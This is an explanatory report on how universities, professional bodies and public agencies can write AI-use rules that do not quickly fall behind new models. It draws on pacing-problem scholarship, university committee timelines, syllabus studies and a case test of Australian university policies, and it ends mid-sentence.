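# Writing institutional AI rules that new models do not quickly make obsolete

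## Why rules on AI use fall behind

Universities, professional bodies and public agencies write rules on how people may use artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a university decides whether students may draft essays with a chatbot, a bar association decides what lawyers must check before filing AI-generated text, and a government department decides which documents its staff may paste into an outside company's system. Most of these rules date from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most concern general-purpose AI, which can write, program, summarize and answer questions, unlike older software that did one job.

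Developers release new models (the trained programs inside AI systems) every few months. Few institutions can amend their rules that often, so a rule's assumptions about AI may already be out of date when it comes into force. Technology in general tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem.

### Who makes the rules, and which ones bind

A university's power over students comes from the terms on which it admits them, and its power over staff from their employment contracts. It can forbid a tool in an exam, require students to say how they used one, refuse credit and, in serious cases, expel. It has little power over anyone else. A professional body has power over its members. Where the law requires a license to practice, as it commonly does for lawyers and doctors, professional discipline can end a career. Where membership is voluntary,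 expulsion is about the worst penalty a member can face. Research journals and conferences, many of which professional societies run, have a narrower power, which is to reject or withdraw a paper. A public agency can instruct its employees much as any employer can, but it can bind the public only within powers that a legislature has given it.

A binding instrument is a policy, procedure, statute or formal rule whose breach an institution can punish. Guidance is official advice that explains or supplements a binding instrument and is easier to change. The same distinction applies to the rules for companies that develop AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the legal requirements of the European Union's AI Act with the non-binding advice in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0.

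A university's binding rule that students must submit their own work may stand for decades while its guidance page on grammar checkers changes every term. Changing the guidance usually requires fewer approvals. However, the university cannot punish a student merely for ignoring guidance, and a recently changed page gives students only limited assurance about how a disciplinary panel will interpret the rule.

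### The pacing problem and its critics

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the pacing problem. In the introduction, Andrew Askland describes how drafters base a rule on a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until the rule's concepts no longer fit it. He also worries that judges, legislators and regulators will misapply even a good principle if they have the facts wrong.

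An American air-pollution law shows how easily this happens. In 1990 Congress set graduated requirements for states based on how far each one exceeded an ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. Congress did this even though it knew that the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review the limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the way of measuring it. The graduated requirements no longer made sense, and long litigation followed.

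The other main reason rules fall behind is slow procedure, much of which exists for good reasons. In *Tempo conflict at the heart of AI in higher education*, Aghnia argues that universities deliberate because they need process to be fair and consistency to maintain standards. Taking too long leaves students and teachers to use AI unofficially and settle their own norms, but hurrying leads to poorly scrutinized decisions and uneven treatment. The article is an opinion piece without data, and Aghnia cofounded a new college that it presents as a contrast to older ones. Its explanation of why committees are slow is still hard to fault, and it suggests that speeding them up is only part of the answer.

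Some legal scholars think people are far too quick to claim a "pacing problem", in which law falls behind technology. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) retells a story about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case over a butter churn because there was no law about churns. Existing law already covers most new things. For example, Bennett Moses's earlier *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* notes that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further. It describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation, and the resulting special-purpose rules entrench established firms and prove brittle. It argues that the general principles of the common law (law that judges develop case by case) work better.

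A university can fall back on its rules on plagiarism, confidentiality and fraud, though it has no common law of its own. Most of these rules predate chatbots, and a drafter should find out what they already cover before writing new ones.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained the trouble with waiting until a technology's effects are clear in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the central passages and tests the argument.

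Collingridge argues that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms are or will be and are able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. In 1908 the design and use of the car were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing many of them too. Collingridge writes that once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow."

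An institution that writes rules on AI use can control how its own people use a model but cannot redesign it, and the dilemma applies to that use too. In the first year, nobody knows how chatbots affect students' learning. By the time researchers have measured the effect, teachers have rebuilt courses around the tool, the university has signed a software contract, and a cohort of students has never written an essay without a chatbot.

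Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and that the mistake costs little to undo. Croy sees the appeal of this but objects that ease of correction costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring car exhaust, because nobody knew that exhaust would matter. Croy argues that if people were totally ignorant of a technology's effects, they would have no reason to favor the correctable option over any other. With most technologies, people can predict some of the effects but not all, and that partial prediction justifies spending money on flexibility.

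The next AI model is almost certain to arrive within months, though its effects are uncertain. That near-certainty is enough to justify building a way to correct rules on AI use, but not to settle how much to spend on one.

The historical record is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that industrial countries have cut pollution and made civil aviation very safe. Pollution was manageable because even new machines emit familiar substances that behave in familiar ways, and aviation was manageable because competent organizations run standardized equipment and share what they learn from failures. The article says risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI use in a university or a law firm looks much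 more like these harder cases, because its effects depend on what thousands of people choose to do with a tool whose abilities nobody can fully list.

### Four ways a new technology unsettles a rule

Bennett Moses divides the legal problems that follow technological change into four kinds, with examples from railroads, computing and in vitro fertilization, and AI use can cause all four.

**A need for new rules.** Technology sometimes makes possible an act that no rule-maker had considered. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. If a benefits office gives an agent access to its files and email, the agent could assess an unusual claim, write up the reasons and send the letter before any official has read it. The office may have no rule requiring a human to read such letters before they are sent, because until recently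 a human had to write them.

**Uncertainty about old rules.** Reasonable people can disagree about what an existing rule means for a new case. In vitro fertilization made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" now needed to define the word. Bennett Moses saw a similar ambiguity in the word "author" once computers began to generate works. If a student supplies the argument and a chatbot supplies the sentences, the requirement that an essay be "the student's own work" has at least two defensible readings.

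A rule can be clear and still cover too much or too little. A ban on "AI tools" in coursework also covers the dictation software that a student with an injured hand relies on. A ban on "chatbots" doesn't cover the same writing help once a word processor offers it from a menu. In both cases, the drafter used a label to stand in for the rule's purpose, and the label no longer matches that purpose.

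**Obsolescence.** A rule may stay in force after the fact that justified it has changed. A California statute of 1872 treated a husband living with his wife as the father of her child unless he was impotent, which made some sense when there was hardly any other way to rule him out. Blood tests removed that justification, and the state changed the rule in 1980. AI can make a rule obsolete much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems now pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do three years earlier. A professional body that had let candidates take a test at home with internet access, because no software could pass it, would still have that rule after the reason for it was gone.

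Better drafting prevents only some of this. A careful drafter can settle in advance whether a bicycle counts as a "vehicle." But Bennett Moses, drawing on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, argues that no drafter can do the same for things nobody has yet imagined, because the world can always change in a way that makes a clear word unclear. So a rule that has fallen behind was not necessarily bad when its makers adopted it, and they may only have lacked a way to repair it.

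### How large the mismatch looks for AI

The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the facts can change while lawmakers are still at work. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this point, and one of its examples is the use of training compute, the computing power that goes into building a model, as a threshold for legal duties. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organizations. The report also found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Its evidence runs only to December 2025, so that figure is about a year old.

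Policymakers then face what the Report calls an "evidence dilemma." If they act early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. If they wait for firm evidence, people go unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with more weight on the risks of acting too soon. However, the comparison is between the speed of AI development and the speed of national legislation. A university committee or an agency's policy office can move faster than a parliament, so the size of the mismatch has to be measured for each institution.

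A survey of European specialists reached a similar conclusion. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used the Policy Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds and share results between rounds. It is a variant of the Delphi method designed to bring out disagreement as well as agreement. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Most were academics, staff of think tanks and campaign groups, or officials of the European Commission and Parliament. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. Because the researchers reported only general findings between rounds and let newcomers join, the study is closer to two linked surveys than to one panel refining its answers.

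In the first round, 18 of the 22 panelists (81%) said it was "likely" or "very likely" that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps. The other four chose the midpoint. One respondent objected in the comments that this argument is old and not always true, because regulation exists to set the values that new technologies must meet.

In the second round, respondents rated what would keep the AI Act flexible and "future-proof." Fifteen of the 18 rated enforcement resources as important, while 11 said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI. Powers to update the law came between the two. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that durable regulation depends more on implementation than on technical drafting. The evidence for this is limited, since the difference is only four people, the panel included almost nobody from industry, and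 they answered before the Act came into force. But it is some evidence against the idea that the right wording will solve the pacing problem by itself.

### Three approaches that answer different questions

People who want a rule to last usually use one of three approaches. Cars can illustrate all three, starting from an example in Bennett Moses.

A **technology-neutral rule** concerns a use, effect or duty and names no particular technology. For example, a rule that every car must be able to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road is technology-neutral, because it allows any brake that can do this. A rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes is technology-specific. Technology-neutral rules are meant to survive new inventions, but Bennett Moses doubts that they always will. A future car that braked poorly but bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would fail the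 stopping test even though it served the rule's purpose.

A **principles-based rule** states a general standard and leaves its application to judgment, as in "cars must be able to stop safely." A detailed rule lists in advance what is allowed and forbidden. The stopping-distance requirement is both technology-neutral and detailed, so a rule can be neutral without being general, though people often confuse the two properties.

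A **sunset clause** makes a rule lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. A **review clause** requires the institution to re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force meanwhile. Neither clause affects what the rule covers or how precise it is.

The three approaches therefore settle what a rule covers, how precisely it does so, and for how long. A drafter has to decide all three, and can combine the answers freely. Here are four versions of a university rule on essays:

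| | Detailed | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-specific** | Students may use ChatGPT for an outline but not for the text. | Students must use chatbots responsibly. |
| **Technology-neutral** | Students must list every person or program that supplied wording, and mark the passages. | Submitted work must give an honest picture of what the student can do. |

Any of these rules could have a sunset clause, but it would be most useful for the ChatGPT rule, which depends on one product and on a guess about how students use it. The sentence about an honest picture would probably not need changing by the time it expired. A university might reasonably make that sentence a permanent binding rule and put the list of permitted tools in guidance that expires every summer.

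## Measuring how far a rule lags behind the models

To measure how far a rule has fallen behind, an institution needs to know how old the rule's facts are and how much AI has changed since they were gathered. A rule's evidence age is the time since anyone last gathered the facts behind it, and an institution can usually work this out from its minutes. The change in AI is harder to measure. Developers announce new models constantly, but a model that makes one rule obsolete may not affect another.

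### How fast the models change

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as frontier-level AI for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. According to the independent tester Artificial Analysis, it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

Google's pace over the summer was about half that. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers the Flash line, which Google builds to be quick and cheap. One of the four, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came three weeks after the previous update, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). Yet Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was due in June and still hadn't appeared in early September. The measured release rate therefore depends heavily on which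 models one counts. A university tracking every Google model that summer would have recorded at least four releases, but none if it tracked only flagships.

Test scores come closer to measuring ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later got 7.8% on the standard setup. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, and by November the best scores on that setup were above 70%.

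These figures depend on how the tester runs the model. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second setup uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the second setup and 17.5% on the standard setup at low reasoning effort. A committee that writes "AI cannot yet do this" in its minutes should also record which model it tried, with what settings and on what date. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether the models improved or the first test was poor.

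### Two university timetables

The dates below come mostly from two long reports on AI in teaching published in the summer of 2026: Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* and a report by an ad hoc committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| | Brown | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set up the committee | March 2025 | January 2026 |
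| Draft report | February 2026 | No published draft |
| Final report | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Time from start to final report | 16 months | 7 months |
| Main evidence | Syllabi from 2023–24 and 2024–25; feedback from nearly 700 people | Surveys from fall 2025 and spring 2026; listening sessions |
| What instructors got for fall 2026 | Optional syllabus templates | An optional menu of four policies |

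Brown University's original charge asked how the university could build the capacity to "rapidly respond to future developments." Sixteen months later, Brown had recommendations but no rule. According to Brown's *Committees and Reports*, a second committee was to produce templates by August 18, and the campus would then spend the fall discussing whether to have a university-wide baseline policy. Changing the academic codes, the step that would bind students, is listed for the medium term.

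Brown's lag is either 16 months or still growing, depending on what counts as a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots and labor markets, but it offers a useful test. Under that test, the lag ends only with a substantive response, such as a changed enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review or money that reaches the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. For a student facing a disciplinary panel, the changed obligation is what matters, and by that standard Brown's lag had not ended when the fall semester began.

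MIT is harder to score because its lack of a single rule is partly deliberate. *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (Levy, 2026) states that for fall 2026, as in earlier years, there were no Institute-wide requirements for setting AI policies in classes. The committee had argued against a single rule because it would be too loose for some courses and too strict for others, so it would be unfair to count all of the gap as delay. But the committee did want every course to post a clear policy with reasons, and that had not become a requirement.

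The two reports differ more in how old their data are than in how quickly they were produced. Brown University's *GAITL Report and Next Steps for GenAI* (2026) reports that more than half of nearly 3,000 syllabi stated no policy on AI, and treats this as an urgent need for clarity. The oldest of those syllabi date from the fall of 2023, nearly three years before the report, and the newest were about a year and a half old. Brown's instructors may have written many AI policies since then, which the audit can't show. Chandrakasan, Nobles and Levy announced in March, in *An important AI update* (2026), that MIT's committee would survey the whole community that spring, so the committee's newest numbers were only a few months old in August.

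MIT is not always this quick. It launched a group on the use of scholarly work to train AI in April 2025 (*Working Group on Scholarly Content and Generative AI*), and the recommendations are dated May 2026, 13 months later (MIT, 2026). Instructors also told the teaching committee that even small changes to curriculum requirements were slow and burdensome. The committee wanted departments to make such changes without "year-long review processes," according to Higher Ed Dive. These delays matter for AI rules because a new policy on take-home exams may be useless until a department can replace the exam.

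Blekhman (2026), in *Universities are failing this AI moment*, describes the usual sequence: a task force, a report, a second committee to implement it, a pilot in one unit, and a review a year later. Blekhman worries that by the time MIT carries out its recommendations, AI will have changed so much that they may no longer be relevant. That seems right about only some of them. Advice about which exam software is too buggy to use could expire within a year. The recommendation that each course explain why AI is allowed or forbidden doesn't depend on any particular model, so a two-year delay would hurt students but wouldn't make the advice obsolete.

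### The average age of the evidence

Simple arithmetic shows how much a slow process costs. Suppose an institution takes A months to get from gathering its evidence to adopting a rule, and adopts a new version every R months. On the day of adoption, the evidence is A months old. It ages by a month every month until the next version takes over, by which time it is A + R months old. The average over the life of the rule is halfway between the two:

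**mean evidence age = A + R/2**

| Adoption time (A) | Revision interval (R) | Age on adoption | Age just before replacement | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 36 months | 14 | 50 | 32 |
| 14 months | 12 months | 14 | 26 | 20 |
| 2 months | 36 months | 2 | 38 | 20 |
| 2 months | 12 months | 2 | 14 | 8 |

Cutting the adoption time by a month lowers the mean lag by a month, twice as much as cutting the revision interval by a month. Reducing the mean lag from 32 months to 20 requires cutting either 12 months from the adoption time or 24 months from the revision interval.

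Faster adoption is still not always the better choice. Consultation usually takes up most of A, and people who had no say in a rule may feel less bound by it. Shortening R from three years to one, however, triples the number of revisions that someone has to draft, explain and teach. Research conferences that rewrite their policies for each annual meeting get an R of 12 without extra effort.

The mean lag is shortest when a committee starts each review on the day it adopts the last one. If each review takes A months, R then equals A and the mean lag is 1.5A. For a university with Brown's 16 months, that is 24 months. To get below this, a committee would have to overlap its reviews or take in evidence later in the process.

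Gathering newer evidence is often the easiest way to reduce the lag. A is measured from the last time anyone gathered the facts, so a committee can shorten it by gathering some of them again just before it votes. Brown's audit is a good candidate for repeating. Another researcher, whose study is discussed below, used a language model to code more than 31,000 syllabi, which would have taken about 3,000 hours by hand. A university with similar software could rerun an audit of 3,000 syllabi shortly before adopting a rule and report the current figure.

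The formula assumes regular revisions. The same number of revisions at irregular intervals leaves a rule older on average. If a rule is first revised after 12 months and then again after another 60, the average interval is 36 months, but the time since the last revision averages 26 months over the six years, because the rule spends most of that period in the long gap. Regular three-yearly revisions would give 18 months. The general expression is the sum of the squared intervals divided by twice their sum, which in this example is 3,744/144. An institution should therefore use the dates on which it changed the rule, not the schedule in its handbook, since a rule due for annual review may have gone unchanged for years.

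### How instructors changed their own rules

Instructors can revise their policies much faster than committees can. An instructor who tries the current tools in August, posts a course policy in September and rewrites it in January has an A of about one month and an R of about five, for a mean evidence age of three and a half months. Two studies of syllabi show how instructors have used this freedom.

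*From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) followed five semesters at St. John Fisher University, a small private university in Rochester, New York. The university gave instructors a standard AI statement in 2023 and revised it in the summers of 2024 and 2025. Instructors had to mark AI use as prohibited, permitted or required. Coders then checked more than 3,300 syllabi, which took little judgment because they only had to see which statement each one contained.

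| Semester | AI prohibited throughout | AI prohibited for some work only | AI required for at least some work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | 57% | Not an option | 3% |
| Spring 2024 | 52% | Not an option | 3% |
| Fall 2024 | 32% | 20% | 5% |
| Spring 2025 | 34% | 18% | 4% |
| Fall 2025 | 23% | 36% | 8% |

Total bans dropped from 57% to 23%, and more than half of that drop came between spring and fall 2024, when the university changed the form. Instructors previously had to choose one answer for the whole course, but the new form let them give different answers for different assignments. The new statement also told all students that they could use AI for things like brainstorming and personal study, so a complete ban no longer matched the university's policy. Sabourin reads the drop as a significant cultural shift, and some of it surely is, but these changes may explain part of it.

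The comparison between fall 2024 and fall 2025 is cleaner because the categories stayed the same. Total bans fell from 32% to 23%, but the share of courses with any ban rose from 52% to 59%. Instructors were narrowing their bans to particular assignments, and some were adding bans where they'd had none. Sabourin reports a "more than five-fold" rise in the number of courses that require AI, from 14 to 79. The number of syllabi also grew, so the share of courses that require AI rose less, from 3% to 8%.

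The larger study, from a big public university in Texas, is Chirikov's *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (2026), which used a language model to analyze 31,692 syllabi from 2021 to 2025. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) reports that highly restrictive policies eased in every field except the arts and humanities. The share of syllabi with a request that students credit AI use rose from 1% in spring 2023 to 29% by the end of 2025.

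By then, the policies varied widely by task. Of those that mentioned drafting or revising, 79% forbade AI for it, compared with 65% for reasoning and problem-solving, 20% for coding and technical work, and 17% for editing or proofreading. A university-wide rule that simply permits or forbids AI would contradict a large share of these instructors either way.

Dormway's *The AI Policy Patchwork*, from a company's website, appears to show the opposite. It covers 2,719 syllabi from several institutions that mention AI, collected up to August 2026, and classes 79.4% of them as restrictive. Only 1.4% openly encourage AI. But Dormway counts a course as restrictive if students need permission first, so many of Sabourin's mixed courses might fall in that group. The count is also a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether restrictions are becoming more or less common. It is still a reason not to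 assume that instructors have stopped restricting AI.

Neither syllabus study shows that new models caused the changes. At St. John Fisher, the 2024 revision followed complaints that one statement per course was too crude and a growing belief that the university couldn't fully prohibit AI. Chirikov suggests that outright bans fade possibly because they are hard to enforce. In both accounts, instructors were responding to what their students did with AI, and a model could have been available for months before students' use of it showed up in a classroom. For example, the Brown economist Robert Serrano changed his exams and homework after students used AI to cheat on a take-home exam, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026).

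Setting rules course by course lets instructors update them quickly, but students then face rules that differ from course to course. One Brown student told the newspaper that "nobody has a clue of what to do." Instructors also can't revise a policy each semester if they never write one, and more than half of the Brown syllabi had no policy.

### Why governments rewrote their AI rules

People who invoke the pacing problem often assume that AI rules are short-lived because of new models. Three government rules from 2024 are a good test of this assumption, since all three changed within about two years.

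| Rule | Starting date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office's memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI | Issued March 2024 | Replaced April 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Signed May 2024, to apply from February 2026 | Postponed to June 2026, then repealed in May 2026 |
| High-risk rules in the EU's AI Act | In force August 2024, to apply from August 2026 or August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

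The American memorandum, M-24-10 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to test AI before using it where people's rights or safety were at stake. A companion memorandum on buying AI followed in the fall of 2024. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which both memoranda carried out, and days later ordered the budget office to revise them within 60 days. The replacements came out in April, when the companion had been in place for about six months.

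An election led to the revision of the 2024 text. Models did improve between March 2024 and April 2025, but the order to revise rested on a different policy toward AI, and the new memorandum kept many of the old requirements, including chief AI officers and testing before high-stakes use. If better models had made the 2024 text unworkable, one would expect those requirements to have changed most.

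Colorado's law covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite doubts about its burden on companies, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it. That December, a presidential order against state AI laws singled Colorado out for criticism. The following May, the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a law that also redefined the systems covered. Better monitoring of model releases would not have saved the act, because the fight was mostly about the cost of compliance and whether states should regulate AI in this way. Much of the software at issue, such as programs that score loan applicants, is older than ChatGPT.

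Late preparation caused most of the delay in the EU. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, when the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. It presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut the cost of regulation. According to Liu, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and university admissions now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. The Commission first proposed the act in April 2021, so at least six and a half years will have passed between the first draft of the high-risk rules and their application. A postponement usually gives companies and regulators time to prepare, but it also adds to the evidence age unless someone rechecks the facts in the meantime.

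New models helped cause one large change to the AI Act. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, but the final text has one. Negotiators settled most of it in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to such models. Their arrival was a much bigger change than the monthly release of a slightly improved chatbot.

Three cases are too few to show how often models cause revisions in general. A revision also doesn't show that a rule had stopped fitting, since a legislature can repeal a law that still fits and keep one that no longer does. But the cases are evidence against blaming fast-changing technology for every short-lived AI rule. An institution can guard against that mistake by recording why it made each change. If most changes resulted from a new dean or a legal challenge, quicker reviews of AI capabilities will not make its rules last longer.

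### Counting only the releases that matter

At the summer's pace of about one Flash model a month, evidence that is 32 months old would be some 32 Google models behind. Usually, though, most of those models change nothing the rule depends on. On July 21, 2026, Google released three models at once, all focused on efficiency, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). One of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, used up to 17% fewer output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces and that customers pay for, and no university needs to rewrite its essay policy because of that change.

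Sometimes the change that makes a rule obsolete has already happened. The MIT committee found that AI could already give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. If a homework rule assumed otherwise, its lag runs from the date that assumption stopped being true, however many models have come out since.

So a drafter can write down each factual assumption behind a rule as a statement that could prove false, then check whether each new release makes any of them false. Here are four invented assumptions, checked against five real releases from summer 2026: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash Cyber and 3.7 Flash from Google, and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

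| Assumption behind the rule | Releases that should reopen it |
|---|---|
| "A chatbot cannot pass our take-home exam." | None, because earlier models could probably pass already |
| "It would cost too much to have AI read every application we receive." | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model for processing documents in bulk |
| "Software cannot click through our online ethics training without step-by-step instructions." | GPT-6 Astra, given its results on unfamiliar games |
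| "An outside company may keep whatever our staff paste into its chatbot." | None, because this depends on the company's contract |

Two of the five releases count, each for only one rule. A score on ARC-AGI-3 would be irrelevant to nearly every university policy, but it bears directly on the ethics training. The cheap model shows that a lower price can matter as much as a new ability, because many rules implicitly depend on something being too expensive to do at scale.

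A rule's lag starts when the people it covers can use the new model, which may be well after the announcement. Google at first offered Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws, only to governments and selected partners, so it gave students nothing new. Price also limits access. The MIT committee noted that the top commercial plans cost as much as $200 a month, while the university's own platform gives each person up to $30 a month in credits. Only some students there can have AI finish a substantial course project overnight. A course-project rule's assumption about what AI can do fails when those students get access, even if nothing appears to have changed in a test on the free tools.

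Reviewers should always compare a new model with the assumption the drafter wrote down, not just with the previous model. Five small improvements can together make that assumption false, even if none of them looked important when it came out.

Once an institution has kept this record for a while, it can estimate how often releases affect a given rule. Multiplying that rate by the rule's mean evidence age gives the average number of relevant changes the rule is behind. If a relevant change comes about once a year, a rule with a mean evidence age of 32 months will be 2.7 changes behind on average, and a rule with a mean of 8 months will be about 0.7 behind. If the assumptions behind a rule fail only once a decade, a mean evidence age of 32 months puts it about a quarter of a change behind, and there is little reason to speed up the committee's process.

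## Testing existing rules against current uses of AI

Before redrafting its rules, a committee can check which questions they already answer. It writes short descriptions of how people use AI now, applies the existing documents to each one, and records the answer and the document it came from. The committee usually needs to redraft only where a case has no answer or has conflicting answers.

### How to run a case test

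A good case is two or three sentences long and states the facts that might matter: what the AI did, how much of its output the person kept, whether they disclosed using it, and what the task's instructions said. For example, a case might read, "A student asks a chatbot for an outline, writes the essay without further help, and explains this in a note at the end. The assignment sheet does not mention AI." The committee can then change one fact at a time. If removing the note changes the answer, disclosure matters under the rules.

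The committee also needs all of the institution's AI policy documents, and there are usually more than people expect. In *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a median of six per university across 101 American universities. It helps to search for them as a student would, without asking the people who wrote them.

The committee checks binding rules first, then guidance. Suppose the binding policy requires essays to be "the student's own work," a library page lists outlining as an acceptable use of AI, and a teaching-center page tells students to ask their instructor, who hasn't mentioned AI. The committee would record the binding policy as unclear, the two pages as conflicting, and the outcome as "no answer." Adding a sentence about what applies when the instructor hasn't mentioned AI would fix this without reopening the integrity policy.

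### Fifteen cases at 20 Australian universities

In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) ran a test like this on 138 public documents from 20 Australian universities, collected in July 2026. Of these, 59 were binding instruments and 79 were guidance.

Twelve of the 15 cases combine four amounts of AI help with three kinds of disclosure. The AI supplies an outline, rewrites the student's language, writes one paragraph that the student keeps, or writes most of a first draft. The student discloses this fully, doesn't disclose it, or makes a false declaration. In the other three cases, one student finds sources with AI and checks them, another hands in references that AI made up, and a third discloses using an AI outline in an assignment that banned AI.

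Applying 15 cases to 20 universities gives 300 classifications:

- Clearly permitted, meaning direct and unconditional authorization: none
- Permitted with conditions: 27 (9.0%)
- Potential policy breach, meaning that a rule may apply but its scope is unclear: 97 (32.3%)
- Clearly prohibited: 120 (40.0%)
- Indeterminate, meaning that the documents are insufficient or contradictory: 56 (18.7%)

These totals are a poor measure of how strict the universities are. In ten of the 15 cases, the student conceals the AI use, lies about it, hands in invented references or ignores a ban. In the five cases where the student does nothing obviously dishonest, only 19 of 100 classifications are "clearly prohibited" and 32 are "indeterminate." The count of zero for "clearly permitted" is also partly due to the definition, because any requirement to ask or disclose moved a case into the next category.

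The individual cases are more useful to a drafter. The table counts universities:

| Case | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources found with AI, then checked | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| AI outline, disclosed | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| AI rewriting, disclosed | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| One AI paragraph, disclosed | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| AI first draft, disclosed | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
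| AI first draft, false declaration | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| References invented by AI | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| AI outline despite an explicit ban | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The documents were much clearer about AI text that ends up in the essay than about AI help that adds no text to it. Existing rules on authorship and editing often covered pasting in an AI-written paragraph. But the rules at 16 of the 20 universities did not cover using AI to find sources and then checking them, which is probably among the most common uses.

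Existing bans on fabrication already covered invented references, at least arguably, at 19 of the 20 universities, so a new rule against fake AI citations would be a low priority. The unanimous result for the explicit ban is less informative than it looks, because the ban is part of the case itself. It does confirm that all 20 universities let assignment instructions determine what is allowed.

Disclosure made little difference. Omitting it led to a stricter classification at only four universities for rewriting and three for a first draft. Under most of these policies, disclosing AI use does not by itself make it acceptable, though many students probably assume it does.

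Binding instruments did not address generative AI in 100 of the 300 combinations, and guidance clarified 88 of those. A search of only the binding instruments would therefore have found many gaps that guidance had already filled. Guidance resolved more cases when it included a default. At Curtin University and RMIT University, the binding instruments did not address generative AI in any of the 15 cases. Curtin's guidance prohibits use without written permission, and only one case there was indeterminate. RMIT's guidance refers students to their course requirements but has no default for courses without any, and ten cases there were indeterminate.

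RMIT isn't unusual in leaving the decision to instructors. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that 14 left the default to staff. Leaving it to staff can work well if the university also sets a rule that applies when they set none.

Poudyal ends with six questions that a university's documents should answer:

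1. Does the assignment itself allow or forbid this use?
2. If it doesn't mention AI, what applies, and who can change that?
3. Must the student disclose the use, and is disclosure separate from permission?
4. Did the AI help with the process, rewrite text or write it?
5. Did the student check the claims and references?
6. Which document controls if two of them conflict?

A committee can use these as the columns of its own record. An empty cell in the second or sixth column is usually the easiest to fill, because it often needs only a sentence or two.

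### How far two readers agreed

A second person coded 75 of the 300 combinations without seeing Poudyal's answers. The two agreed on 43, or 57.3%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

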